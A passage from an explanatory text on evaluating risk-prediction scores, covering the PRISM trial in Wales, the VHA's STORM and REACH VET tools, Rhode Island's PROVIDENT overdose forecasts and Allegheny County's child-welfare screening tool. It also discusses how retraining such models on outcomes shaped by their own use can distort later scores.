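A before-and-after study of cluster A would show a rise of 12 admissions, and readers might attribute all of them to the score. Cluster B had the same winter without the score, and its admissions rose by 10, so only the other 2 can be attributed to the score. The random order matters because practices that chose their own start dates might differ in other ways. For example, enthusiastic GPs might start first, and their admissions might already have been falling.

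By spring both clusters have the score, so the figures in that column can't be used to separate its effect from the season's. The same is true of the last seven months of PRISMATIC. Researchers can use data from those months to compare practices with longer experience of PRISM with newer users, but every practice had been given PRISM, so none could serve as a control. The trial also could not test sustained use, since most practices had stopped using PRISM by then.

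### Two scales, two answers

Snooks, Bailey-Jones and colleagues give most results on two scales in *Predictive risk stratification model* (2018), a longer account of the trial. The original scale is each patient's yearly rate, y. The log scale is ln(1 + y), which reduces the influence of the few patients with very many admissions. The table shows average yearly figures per patient, then the differences after adjustment for factors such as age, season and trend, with 95% confidence intervals.

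| | Without PRISM | With PRISM | Difference, original scale | Difference, log scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency admissions | 0.161 | 0.167 | 0.005 (−0.007 to 0.016) | 0.011 (0.010 to 0.013) |
| Emergency-department visits | 0.359 | 0.361 | 0.006 (−0.005 to 0.016) | 0.030 (0.028 to 0.032) |
| Outpatient visits | 1.704 | 1.717 | 0.035 (−0.014 to 0.085) | 0.055 (0.051 to 0.058) |
| Days in hospital | 0.792 | 0.728 | −0.010 (−0.051 to 0.031) | 0.029 (0.026 to 0.031) |
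| Health-care cost | £1,535 | £1,548 | £76 (£46 to £106) | |

The published conclusion is based on the log-scale analysis, in which hospital use rose on all four measures. On the original scale, all four intervals include zero. The trial paper and its funder's summary also give different sizes for the rise in admissions. The trial paper reports 1%, but 0.011 on this log scale means a 1% rise in one plus the rate, not in the rate itself. The funder's summary, NIHR Evidence's *Introducing a primary care risk prediction tool did not reduce emergency admissions*, gives about 3%, which matches 0.005 divided by 0.161.

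The log scale can also show a rise when the admission rate has not changed, because the two phases of the trial differed in length. Patients spent an average of 226 days in the phase without PRISM and 364 days in the phase with it. Suppose 1,000 patients have 100 emergency admissions a year, nobody has more than one, and PRISM changes nothing. In 226 days, 62 patients have an admission. Each has a yearly rate of 1.62, which becomes 0.96 on the log scale, so the average over all 1,000 patients is 0.0595. In 364 days, about 100 patients have an admission. Each has a yearly rate of 1.00, which becomes 0.69, so the average is 0.0693. The difference between the phases is 0.0098, compared with the rise of 0.011 that the trial reported.

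The adjustments for season and trend may have removed some of this distortion, but the factors listed for the log-scale model of admissions do not include the length of the phase. Among patients in the top risk group, average time in hospital fell from 15.1 to 13.4 days a year, yet the log scale shows a significant increase. Determining how much of the reported rise is real would require a new analysis of the patients' records.

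The rise in cost is harder to dismiss because it is significant on the original scale, but its source is unclear. At the prices the researchers used, the original-scale changes in GP contacts, emergency visits, outpatient visits and days in hospital add up to less than £10 per patient. Planned hospital stays, which they costed at about £3,600 each, could account for the rest, but it is not obvious why PRISM would increase them.

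The intervals may also be too narrow. They are based on 230,099 patients, but only 11 clusters changed over in random order, and the model allowed for lasting differences between practices but not for local changes over time. Taken at face value, the original-scale interval for admissions rules out a fall of more than about 4%. The trial is therefore good evidence that PRISM and the payments did not cause a large reduction, but weak evidence that they caused an increase.

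Patients did not clearly benefit either. Deaths were similar in the two phases, at 9.6 per 1,000 patients a year without PRISM and 9.3 with it. Satisfaction was slightly lower with PRISM. Patients who returned questionnaires reported better physical health with PRISM, but this result is hard to trust. Higher scores are supposed to mean better health, yet the patients at highest risk of admission scored well above those at lowest risk.

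### Explanations for a rise

Snooks and colleagues suggest that the score and the payments drew GPs' attention to unmet needs and made them more willing to send patients to hospital. One GP told Evans and colleagues that the practice had called patients in to write care plans and then had some admitted because they looked unwell. Some of those patients may have been right to be admitted. Patients who got extra attention may also have become more worried about their health and gone to hospital on their own, although GPs generally did not tell them their scores.

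These explanations do not fit the numbers well. A rise of 0.005 admissions per patient would be about 1,150 extra admissions a year among 230,099 people. The reviews mainly targeted the top risk group, which had 1,129 people at the start. To account for this rise, the reviews would have had to cause about one extra admission a year for each of them, but the estimated change in that group was a fall of 0.06, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.1. Days with recorded GP activity also fell in this group, which does not fit well with an explanation based on extra contact.

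Another possibility is that GPs who concentrated on the patients at highest risk had less time for everyone else. The clearest rise on the original scale was among the 15% of patients in the third risk group, at 0.053 admissions a year (0.009 to 0.097). Few of these patients would have had a review, which fits this explanation. But few practices used PRISM intensively, so it is hard to see how it could have taken up so much of GPs' time. With four risk groups and several outcomes, one or two such results could also arise by chance.

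A more basic problem is that PRISM had no effective service to support it. The health board had planned to give practices more access to community teams, but this did not happen, and one GP described almost no response from district nurses. Steventon and Billings (2017), in *Preventing hospital readmissions*, argue that services should consider predicted risk and also "impactibility", meaning whether help is likely to make a difference to the patient. Several Welsh GPs similarly thought they could do more for people at medium risk, because they already knew their sickest patients, who were getting all the help available. This explains why admissions might not fall, but not why they would rise, unless hospital was the only help a GP could offer.

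The trial's results cannot show which of these explanations is correct. They also cannot separate the effect of PRISM from that of the QOF reviews, because each practice started both at once. A trial that randomized the start dates for the score and the paid reviews separately could have distinguished their effects.

### What a retrained model would learn

Suppose that the rise is real and that it came from reviews of high-scoring patients. Take patients whose untreated risk is 0.40, and let reviews raise their risk in proportion to the score:

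new score = 0.40 × (1 + 0.2 × old score)

With a score of 0.40, the recorded risk is 0.432. The next model gives these patients a score of 0.432, which leads to slightly more reviews and a recorded risk of 0.435, where the score settles. Retraining raises the score and keeps these patients near the top of the list, whereas in the Scottish calculation, where help worked, it lowered the score.

An evaluator would have little reason to suspect a problem, because each extra admission would count as a correct prediction. Unlike a score that prompts effective help, this one would seem accurate or even slightly low. The label is also the same whether a patient's GP found a dangerous infection in time or the patient went into hospital unnecessarily.

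PRISM's scores could affect its later scores even without retraining, because its inputs include past hospital stays and outpatient visits. If a review leads to an admission, the patient's score may rise at a later monthly update, and a higher score may lead to another review.

Comparing predictions with outcomes would not reveal the cause. In a sample of patients whose practices did not yet have PRISM, the 250 at highest risk had 186 emergency admissions, compared with the 121 expected from their scores. The researchers had grouped these patients by a score calculated halfway through the year of follow-up, so an admission early in that year could have put someone in the top group. If the same gap had appeared after PRISM arrived, it could easily have looked like an effect of the reviews.

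The staggered start offers a partial remedy. Patients whose practices were still waiting for PRISM formed a temporary hold-out set, and analysts could retrain the model on their records alone. But the wait was short for a model that predicts a year ahead. When the researchers tested PRISM's accuracy on patients whose practices did not yet have it, only 51,570 had both an early score and a full year of records.

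If PRISM had no effect, which the results on the original scale do not rule out, the treated and untreated risks would be the same, and the trial-period records would be safe to use for retraining. That would change if the health board later set up a service that worked.

### Evaluations since the trial

England expanded this approach without a comparable trial. Its health service committed £480 million over 2014–2017 for practices to draw up registers of high-risk patients and manage their care. More than 95% of practices took part, most of them using a risk score. A planned national evaluation never took place. Snooks and colleagues cite a 2016 controlled before-and-after study that found no evidence that case management by a multidisciplinary team benefited patients chosen with risk tools. The Conversation's *NHS spends millions on emergency admission risk tools* puts UK spending on such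 work since 2013 at more than half a billion pounds.

*Improving event prediction using general practitioner clinical judgement* (2024), a later pilot study, tried to improve predictions by adding GPs' own judgement to a risk model. It cites a survey that found 39 different tools in UK primary care. Better predictions might spare GPs from reviewing people who were never going to need hospital, but they would not supply the missing community services.

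PRISMATIC 2 is the main attempt to follow up the Welsh result. In its protocol, *Emergency admission predictive risk stratification models*, Kingston, Snooks and colleagues (2024) describe the consequences of using these tools as still unclear. They plan to examine whether the effects reported in Wales also occurred across England, how GPs changed their practice, and what patients think. English practices did not adopt their tools in random order, so comparing early and late adopters requires assuming that their admissions would have followed the same trend without the tools.

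## Overdose and suicide scores in the United States

The Welsh trial randomised the start dates of only 11 clusters of GP practices. The US Veterans Health Administration (VHA), the health-care arm of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), randomised 140 medical centres when it tested a score for patients prescribed opioids. The VHA also uses a score for suicide risk, and researchers in Rhode Island have tested a score that ranks neighbourhoods by their risk of overdose deaths.

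### STORM and its case reviews

STORM (Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation) estimates the chance that a patient with an opioid prescription will have an overdose or a suicide-related event in the next year. Its inputs include mental-health and addiction diagnoses, high opioid doses, earlier overdoses and emergency visits. *Protocol for evaluating the nationwide implementation of the VA Stratification Tool* describes a dashboard, updated daily, that shows clinicians each patient's score next to recommended safety measures and other treatments for pain.

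In March 2018 the VHA began requiring case reviews for patients with an estimated risk above 16.56%, the top 1%. A team of clinicians with expertise in the patient's main risk factors had to go through the patient's prescriptions and safety measures and note the review in the patient's record. They could add a suicide safety plan, addiction treatment or a kit of naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. The VHA also warned half the centres, chosen at random, that they would get extra support and oversight if they completed too few reviews.

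The VHA then widened the rule in a stepped-wedge trial like the Welsh one. Half of the centres, chosen at random, had to start reviewing patients in the top 5% (scores above 6.09%) in February 2019, and the other half in August. The trial covered the 44,042 patients between the 1% and 5% cut-offs. It could not test reviews for the top 1%, because every centre had to review those patients from the start.

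In the trial, 29.8% of patients under the wider rule had a review, compared with 4.2% under the narrower one. The main outcome was any of nine kinds of serious event, including overdoses, suicide-related events, falls and accidents. In both groups, 12.2% of patients had at least one such event in their VHA records within about four months. Under the wider rule 6.9% of patients died, compared with 6.7% under the narrower one. After the researchers adjusted for the month, the medical centre and patients' characteristics, the odds of death were 22% lower under the wider rule (95% confidence interval 6% to 35%).

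A stepped-wedge trial needs some adjustment for time, but here the adjustments turn a slight rise in deaths into a large fall, and the researchers added deaths as an outcome only after the trial had started. The size of the fall is also hard to believe. A 22% reduction in the odds of death would mean about 14 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients in four months. The wider rule led to about 256 more patients reviewed per 1,000, and at the average death rate about 17 of them would have died. The reviews would have had to save 14 of those 17, unless the "very high" risk rating on the dashboard also changed the care of patients whom nobody formally reviewed. At the cautious end of the interval, the fall is about 4 deaths per 1,000, which is easier to believe.

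The effect may also differ between patients. *Impact of Mandated Case Review Policy on Opioid Discontinuation and Mortality* (Li, Barr and colleagues, 2023) covers 10,685 trial patients on long-term opioids. Under the wider rule, their chance of coming off opioids was 11 percentage points lower and their chance of dying was 3.3 points lower. But among patients newly diagnosed with opioid use disorder during the trial, the odds of death within 90 days were 74% higher under the wider rule (6% to 187%). They were almost six times as high among those who had an opioid prescription before the diagnosis and none after it.

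Reviews may help patients when they keep them in care and harm them when they end a prescription, which would fit both results. The evidence for this is thin. The analyses are secondary, and because a review can itself lead to a diagnosis, the newly diagnosed patients may have differed between the two rules.

### When deaths fall and the label does not

If the wider rule did prevent deaths, it could have done so in several ways without any change in recorded events, and the trial cannot distinguish between them.

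The researchers suggest that reviews bring patients into more contact with VHA staff, who then record more of their events. If reviews cut the events from 160 to 150 but the share recorded rises from 75% to 80%, the records contain 120 events either way. Naloxone could have a similar effect, because a patient who would have died at home may instead survive and reach a hospital, which records an overdose. Or the reviews may prevent deaths unrelated to the label, such as a fatal heart attack in someone who has started seeing a doctor regularly again.

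In each case, a model retrained on recorded events would give these patients about the same score as before, and they would keep their reviews. This avoids the problem in the Scottish calculation, where effective help lowered the score and was withdrawn as a result. However, an analyst who judged the programme by the label would conclude that reviews achieved nothing. The label also can't distinguish patients whom a review helps from those it harms. If long-term opioid patients benefit from reviews and newly diagnosed patients are harmed, the two groups could still have the same rate of recorded events and therefore the same scores.

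The VHA could instead train on deaths, which its records capture far more completely. The labels would then reflect the benefit of the reviews. Using the trial's estimate, recorded mortality would fall from 67 to about 53 per 1,000, and a retrained model would rank the reviewed patients lower because the reviews had prevented deaths.

It is unclear whether the VHA has retrained STORM on patients already under review. The trial supplies some records that are mostly free of the reviews' influence, from patients at centres still under the narrower rule. STORM predicts a year ahead, and only the centres that switched in August 2019 had such patients for longer than that. None of these patients scored in the top 1%. STORM appears to be still in use. An undated article on MeriTalk, a government technology news site, lists it among the AI tools that the VA has deployed or is piloting.

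### REACH VET

The VHA's suicide score covers all its patients, whether or not they take opioids. Since early 2017, the REACH VET programme (Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment) has ranked everyone with a recent VHA visit each month and flagged the top 0.1% at each facility, about 6,700 people nationally. A coordinator passes each name to a clinician, who reconsiders the patient's treatment and contacts them. The VA's head of suicide prevention says in Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025) that these conversations have no script, but that the clinician would typically tell the veteran about the elevated risk and offer help.

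The first version of the model was a logistic regression with 61 predictors, such as recent suicide attempts, emergency visits, diagnoses and certain prescriptions. According to McCarthy's VA slides, *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, the developers used records from 2009 to 2011, taking every patient who died by suicide and a 1% sample of those who survived each month. These records predate the programme, so the programme had not affected them.

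Even a good model will mostly flag people who would not have died by suicide. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET* found that 0.05% of flagged patients died by suicide and that 98.1% of patients who died by suicide had not been flagged. The second figure is high largely because the model was set to flag only one patient in a thousand. Ronald Kessler, the Harvard researcher who helped refine the model, told Government Executive that a different model, applied only to recently hospitalized veterans, would identify three times as many of those who die by suicide for the same effort.

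### Separating the programme from recovery after a crisis

Patients usually enter the top 0.1% after a crisis, because suicide attempts and hospital stays raise the score. Many would have fewer crises in the following months even without a phone call, which statisticians call regression to the mean. To allow for this, McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues applied the model to old records to find the patients it would have flagged in 2014 and 2015 (*Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, 2021). They also followed the 0.2% of patients just below the cut-off in both periods. The study included 173,313 people in all.

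The method, triple differences, compares changes. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of patients with a recorded suicide attempt between the six months before they entered the group and the six months after.

| | Top 0.1% | Next 0.2% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the programme, 2014–2015 | −7 | −3 | −4 |
| With the programme, 2017–2018 | −10 | −4 | −6 |

Flagged patients had a fall of 10 points under REACH VET, and similar patients without the programme had a fall of 7. After subtracting the changes among patients just below the cut-off, 2 points can be attributed to the programme. A before-and-after study of flagged patients would have attributed all 10 points to it.

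McCarthy and colleagues' main figure is 5 percentage points after adjusting for age and sex. The adjustment raised the figure surprisingly far, since neither changes much for the same person within a year. The most likely cause is that the adjusted model works with ratios and converts the result back to percentage points. The method assumes that, without the programme, the gap between the two tiers would have changed by the same amount in both periods. The researchers checked earlier periods and found small but statistically significant departures from this assumption for attempts. However, closer attention to flagged patients probably led staff to record more of their attempts, which would hide part of a real fall.

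Other changes were modest. Flagged patients completed an average of 0.31 more outpatient appointments over six months, and the share of appointments they missed fell by one percentage point. They also had an average of 0.08 fewer mental-health admissions and slightly fewer days with an emergency visit. Among those with no recent safety plan, the chance of getting one rose by about 8 percentage points after adjustment, or 4 without it. The number of outpatient mental-health visits did not clearly change.

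The programme had no detectable effect on deaths. Of 30,288 flagged patients with cause-of-death data, 84 (0.28%) died by suicide within six months, compared with 0.25% of similar patients before the programme began.

### Why a fall in suicides would be hard to see

If REACH VET had cut suicides by 10%, it would have prevented about nine deaths among those 30,288 patients. Chance can move a count of 84 by 18 in either direction, and the comparison relies on three other counts of similar size, which also vary by chance. A rough calculation from all four suggests that only a fall of more than about a third would have been distinguishable from chance. McCarthy and colleagues estimated that they would need at least 430,598 observations to detect a fall of 10%, and they had about 150,000.

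A trial needs about ten times as many patients to detect the same proportional reduction in an outcome that is ten times rarer, and about four times as many to detect a reduction half as large. STORM's evaluators could plan to detect a 15% change in recorded events with 49,280 patients because those events were more than 40 times as common in their trial as suicide was among REACH VET's patients.

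Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, evaluated the programme again with 266,246 observations and up to two years of follow-up. They report hazard ratios, which compare death rates over time. A value below 1 would mean fewer suicides with the programme. The estimates were 1.18 at six months (0.83 to 1.69), 1.25 at twelve (0.94 to 1.67) and 0.92 at 24 (0.68 to 1.24). They calculated that detecting a 10% difference over a year would require about 1.4 million patients. In the first evaluation, patients joined the programme-era groups, including the comparison group, at about 49,000 a year. At that rate, reaching 1.4 million would take almost 30 years.

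Recorded suicide attempts are more common than suicide deaths, so evaluators can measure attempts instead. But a programme that prevents many attempts could still prevent few deaths. Dent and colleagues point out that people who die by suicide tend to be older, are more often male and use more lethal methods than people who survive an attempt.

### Sex, race and the 2025 version

In May 2024 the Fuller Project, a non-profit newsroom, reported in The Markup's *V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm To Decide Who Gets Extra Help* that being a man, and especially a white man, raised a veteran's score. So did being "divorced and male" or "widowed and male", but there was no equivalent for any group of women. The model left out violence by a partner and military sexual trauma, both of which are linked to suicide among female veterans. About one in three women and one in 50 men report military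 sexual trauma when the VA asks.

The VA replied that it had considered military sexual trauma but that other variables predicted suicide better. That is probably true, but it does not answer the complaint, because about 93% of the patients McCarthy and colleagues studied were men. A variable that matters mainly for women can therefore add little to the model's overall accuracy even if it would greatly improve predictions for women. It is less clear how many women missed out on being flagged. Women made up 7% of flagged patients in 2017 and 2018, and by The Markup's figures roughly 9% of VA patients in 2024. Because men have the higher suicide rate, even a perfect model that ranked everyone on one list would flag women at a lower rate than men. A separate list for women would close that gap, but if the number of places were fixed, some men at higher risk would lose theirs.

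Government Executive (2024) reported that Disabled American Veterans, a non-profit, had urged the VA to add both missing factors to its model, and that the VA was updating it. The Markup (2024) reported that Senator Jon Tester introduced a bill in the autumn to force an overhaul.

In June 2025 the VA began using REACH VET 2.0, whose inputs include military sexual trauma and partner violence. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* describes a model with 650 predictors, built on records of more than seven million veterans from 2016 to 2019, and reports that it performed equitably across demographic groups. Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026) listed the programme as still in use that February.

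### Training on patients whom the programme had reached

The 2.0 model's training data run to 2019 and the programme began in early 2017, so clinicians were already acting on the first model's scores for most of that period. Oak Ridge's summary mentions no correction for this, so it is unclear whether the developers made one.

If a retrained model still uses death by suicide as its label, the damage is probably small. According to Kessler, flagged patients account for 2% to 3% of all VA suicides, so preventing even a good share of those deaths would remove few cases from the training data. The ranking at the very top of the list is a more serious worry. Before the programme, 0.25% of the top tier died by suicide within six months, compared with 0.18% of the tier below. If the top tier's rate had fallen by just over a quarter, the difference would have disappeared, and a retrained model might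 no longer have ranked the flagged patients higher. Dent and colleagues' first-year results make so large a fall unlikely. The programme has had no visible effect on deaths, so it leaves little feedback in this label.

Training on suicide attempts is riskier. In *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*, Meerwijk, Finlay and Harris (2025) refitted the first model on 2021 data as a research exercise, with attempts and deaths combined as the label. They tested whether a separate model would work better for veterans involved with the criminal courts, jails or prisons. Among the veterans in this group whom the models flagged, the share who attempted or died by suicide within 30 days rose from 11.7% to 12.4%, which could be due to chance.

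Meerwijk and colleagues acknowledge that REACH VET may have prevented some of the outcomes in their data. They think the effect was most likely small, citing a 5% reduction in the probability of a recorded attempt. But McCarthy and colleagues' estimate is a fall of five percentage points, which could be a large share of the attempts in this group. Fuller recording could instead increase the number of attempts in the data, and it could raise patients' later scores because earlier attempts are an input.

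### PROVIDENT, a score for neighbourhoods

PROVIDENT (Preventing Overdose Using Information and Data from the Environment) ranks Rhode Island neighbourhoods by how many overdose deaths it forecasts there over the next six months. Its developers worked with the state's health department and used data from 2016 to 2020. They aimed to pick a fifth of the state's neighbourhoods, with at least one in every municipality, that would contain at least 40% of the deaths. The neighbourhoods they picked contained 40.2%.

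The researchers randomly assigned the state's 39 cities and towns to two groups. In one group, the health department and community organisations could see the forecasts and direct help to high-risk neighbourhoods. The other group kept its usual surveillance reports and resources. According to *Sometimes I’m interested in seeing a fuller story to tell with numbers*, a study of how organisations used the forecasts, the researchers contracted with several of them to use an online map when deciding where to hand out naloxone and do street outreach.

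The trial ran from November 2021 to August 2024. Its main outcome was the number of fatal and non-fatal overdoses per 10,000 residents. Including non-fatal overdoses makes the outcome less rare, but the researchers count them from ambulance calls, so they miss any overdose where a friend revives the person with naloxone and nobody calls an ambulance. Outreach workers might also persuade more people to call, which would raise the count.

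The researchers first submitted the trial's registry entry in 2021 and posted results there on April 9, 2026. Syfrah, a website that reproduces the entry, lists that date but not the results. Two weeks after posting them, the team discussed its findings in an Australian webinar, NDARC's *Neighbourhood-level forecasting to predict and prevent overdose deaths* (2026).

Spillover, in which help in one area changes outcomes in another, can distort any estimate from the trial. A person can collect naloxone in a town that receives forecasts and use it in one that doesn't. That would improve outcomes in the comparison town and make the forecasts look less effective than they are. Outreach workers who cover several towns may also spend more time where they have forecasts and less where they don't, which could worsen outcomes in the comparison towns and exaggerate the forecasts' benefit.

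| | Overdoses in A | Overdoses in B | Gap between towns | Overdoses actually prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spillover | 40 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Workers move from B to A | 40 | 55 | 15 | 5 |
| Naloxone travels from A to B | 40 | 45 | 5 | 15 |

The trial measures the gap, which is three times the forecasts' true benefit in the second row and one-third of it in the third. Randomising whole towns reduces this error, because most movement between adjacent neighbourhoods stays within one town, but it leaves the trial with only 39 units of very unequal size.

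Spillover also affects retraining. Analysts could use the towns without forecasts as a hold-out set to estimate how many overdoses a town would have without help. If the true figure for a town like A were 50, spillover would make the figure from B's records 55 or 45. Neighbouring towns share drug suppliers, outreach workers and residents, whereas a person held out from a score that ranks patients usually has little contact with the people who get help.

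Past overdoses are among PROVIDENT's inputs, so even if the model is not refitted, a neighbourhood where outreach lowers deaths may drop off the next list and lose the outreach. It is unclear whether the modellers refitted it on data from the trial years. If they did so during the trial, they could not have adjusted for which towns were using the forecasts, because the trial's design kept that information from them. It is also unclear whether Rhode Island has kept using the forecasts since the trial ended.

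## Allegheny County's score for child-neglect reports

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) predicts whether a child will be removed from home. Public authorities make that decision, whereas the VA does not decide whether a patient has an overdose. Staff in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, use the tool's scores to choose which families to investigate. Some investigations end in removal, so the tool could help produce its own labels. The county has limited this risk by hiding the scores from investigators and by training the early versions on records from before the tool existed.

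### The hotline decision

The county's hotline received 15,768 reports in 2017, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). State law requires the county to investigate every report that alleges abuse as the law defines it. The other 11,751 reports mostly alleged neglect, and staff can choose to screen these in (accept them for investigation) or screen them out (close them).

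A call screener enters the details of the household and runs the tool. For each child, the model estimates the chance that a court will order a removal within two years if the county investigates. The tool converts this into a score from 1 to 20. Each score covers 5% of the children in the developers' data, so a child who scores 20 has an estimated risk in the top 5%. Even so, courts remove fewer than half of the children who score 20. The screener sees only the highest score in the household.

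Version 2, which the county introduced in late 2018, uses LASSO, a form of logistic regression that drops variables that add little to the prediction. It kept 126 of 451 candidate variables, which come from child-welfare, jail, juvenile-probation, behavioural-health and birth records, and from the allegation. Race is not an input. The tool gives no score if the county has only basic demographic data on a household. About 10% of reports in April 2017 got no score for this reason.

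If any child scores 18 or more and there is a child under 16, the software defaults to screening in the report and shows the screener a "high-risk" label instead of a number. A supervisor can override the default but must give a written reason. When version 2 came in, 24% of reports met these conditions. Only 15% of children score 18 to 20, but one high-scoring child is enough to put the whole household in the high-risk group. The software also has a default to screen out, which now applies if every child scores 12 or lower and is at least seven.

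Supervisors often override the defaults. Under version 1, which also flagged the highest scores as "mandatory" screen-ins, staff investigated 61% of the flagged reports and 31% of those with low scores. The county attributes many of the overrides to cases involving older children with long histories, in which screeners did not consider the latest allegation abuse or neglect.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) examined how much the score influences screeners. After the tool launched, screening decisions followed the predicted risk of removal more closely than before. But a technical fault made the tool display some wrong scores in its first year, and in those cases screeners' decisions matched the correct score more closely than the displayed one. Screeners were probably relying on the caller's account and the family's records, which they could look up. This evidence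 is limited because the fault affected few reports and most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones.

### What investigators do not see

Only call screeners and their supervisors see the score, not investigators, caseworkers or courts. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan add in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (2026) that screeners work in a central office and investigators in regional ones, so the two groups rarely meet. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool under contract to the county and still work with the county on other projects.

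If investigators could see the score, one who was unsure about a home might lean towards removal after seeing a 20. The removal would then count as a correct prediction, and a retrained model would rate similar families higher. The rule against showing investigators the score prevents this. It also helps evaluators, because the score can then affect removals only by changing which families the county investigates or what goes into their records.

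Those effects can still be large. From 2010 to 2019, 9.2% of the neglect reports that staff screened in led to a child's removal from home within three months. The overall figures imply a rate of about 2.4% for the reports they screened out, where a removal would usually have followed some later contact. Part of the difference is because screeners pick out the more serious reports, but investigators also find problems that would have gone unnoticed without a visit. A high score that prompts an investigation can therefore make a removal more likely even if the investigator never sees the score.

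In 2019 the county said it would explore wider uses, such as giving the scores to investigation supervisors or using them in place of the state's own risk assessment. It acknowledged that this could end up "reinforcing our own system behavior". The rule was still in place in April 2024, when the Allegheny County Department of Human Services published *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*.

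### Removal as the label

Version 1 contained two models. One predicted whether a child would be removed from home within two years if staff screened in the report, and the other predicted whether the child would be reported again within two years if staff screened it out. The screener saw the highest score from either model for any child in the household.

Version 2 dropped the second model. In its methodology report for that version, Allegheny County explains that repeated calls can come from a custody dispute and don't necessarily mean that a child is in danger. Black children are also more overrepresented in reports than at any later stage, so a model that predicts reports tends to give these children higher scores. Comparisons with hospital records suggested that the second model added nothing to the first.

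These are good reasons, but the change also had a drawback. The county itself says that new reports are independent of its child-welfare system because they come from the community. The remaining label prompted the ACLU's complaint that the tool predicts what the agency will do. The county has replied that a judge decides on each removal and that lawyers represent the parents, the child and the county, which makes the outcome "reasonably independent" of the agency. The final decision is, but a judge rules only on cases that the county has investigated and brought to court, and the tool affects which cases those are.

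The county has also changed how it describes the label to the public. In *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), it said the tool predicted foster-care placement, but on its web page it now refers to harm.

Hospital records, which the county does not produce, provide a stronger reply. The developers linked children in the 2010–2014 reports to records of their visits to UPMC Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, which most of the county's children use. They compared children whose reports met the high-risk conditions with the other children. The table gives odds ratios for visits after the report. A ratio of 1.73 means the odds of a visit were 73% higher in the high-risk group.

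| Reason for hospital visit | All children | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Injury from abuse | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide or self-harm | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

High-scoring children were therefore more likely to be hurt, so the score reflects more than the agency's habits, but it is harder to tell how much more. The developers included cancer as a check, because a score for maltreatment should not predict it. They concluded that there was no strong link, but among children who were not Black, the odds of a cancer visit were 68% higher in the high-risk group (95% confidence interval 16% to 143%), a larger increase than for injuries from abuse. Cancer is rare in children, so the estimate is rough. Even so, some of the link with injuries may come from something other than maltreatment, such as how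 readily a family uses that hospital.

The link between scores and injuries is also weaker for Black children, so a high score is weaker evidence that they are in danger. Yet their households are more likely to get the high-risk label. In the data the ACLU auditors analysed, 33% of households with a Black member met the high-risk conditions, compared with 20% of other households.

A link between scores and injuries also cannot show that the model ranks families correctly. Suppose two children are in equal danger, but one has a mother with a long history of agency contact. A model trained on removals might give that child a higher score because agencies watch the family more closely. Even with such errors, children with higher scores could still be injured more often on average across thousands of cases.

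### Training data from before the tool

The developers of version 2 started with 82,211 records, each pairing a child with a report made between April 2010 and July 2014. They followed outcomes until 31 July 2016, and the county launched the tool that August, so no removal in these data can have resulted from a score. Version 2 therefore replaced version 1 without the problem that arose in Scotland, where developers trained version 4 on data from years when GPs were already acting on version 3.

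The data reflect the screeners' own choices. Because the model predicts removal after an investigation, the developers used only the 45,801 records from reports that staff had screened in for investigation. They left out the other 36,410, or 44% of the total, because nobody knows what an investigation would have found. Yet the county uses the model to score every neglect report, including the kind that screeners used to close.

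Training the model only on accepted reports can bias its scores even if the recorded variables are accurate. For example, screeners might receive reports about 1,000 children with identical records and accept the 500 whose callers sounded most alarmed. If 10% of those 500 children were removed from their homes, the model would predict 10% for every child with such records. But perhaps only 4% of the other 500 would have been removed after an investigation, because their callers sounded less alarmed. The right prediction for a new child with these records, before anyone has listened to the call, would then be 7%.

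The data were also becoming outdated. Agencies had changed how they classified mental-health diagnoses, and the benefits data no longer matched the older records, so the developers dropped the benefits variables and most of the behavioural-health ones. A 2014 amendment to state law widened the definition of child abuse and the list of people who must report it, which changed the mix of reports. The developers trained the model on reports from up to July 2014, so it could not fully reflect these changes.

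It is only partly clear which data later versions of the model were trained on. The county updated the model several times in 2019, and its researchers and the ACLU auditors number the versions differently. The auditors found that the model in use in July 2021 followed the version 2 procedures and that its scores still ranked children against those reported between 2010 and 2014. So five years after the launch, the training data probably did not yet reflect the tool's own effects. By 2023 the county was using a newer version, and it is unclear which years of data that version was trained on.

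If the county trains on records from after August 2016, the effect will depend on which records it uses. Suppose the county receives 1,000 high-scoring reports a year, 10% of investigations lead to removal, and 3% of the children in screened-out reports are removed after a later call. Suppose also that staff screened in 500 of these reports before the tool and screen in 700 with it.

| | Removals | Rate in all reports | Rate in screened-in reports |
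|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 65 | 6.5% | 10.0% |
| With the tool, if the extra 200 are just as risky | 79 | 7.9% | 10.0% |
| With the tool, if the extra 200 are half as risky | 69 | 6.9% | 8.6% |

A model trained on all reports would rate these families higher after the tool arrived, although the children are in no greater danger, so the prediction would be self-fulfilling. The developers prevent this in the second row by training only on screened-in reports. In the third row, training only on those reports lowers the recorded risk, because they now include families whom screeners would have had good reason to screen out without the tool. Investigations can also lead to services that keep a family together, which would lower the recorded risk further and might mean that similar families are not investigated later.

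Abuse reports offer a partial check on the model because the county investigates all of them, whatever the score, which avoids selective labels at the screening stage. A model that predicted removals well for screened-in neglect reports but badly for abuse reports might have learned the screeners' habits. Alternatively, it might be unsuited to abuse cases, since 64% of abuse reports allege physical maltreatment, compared with 9% of neglect reports.

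### How the tool changed investigations and removals

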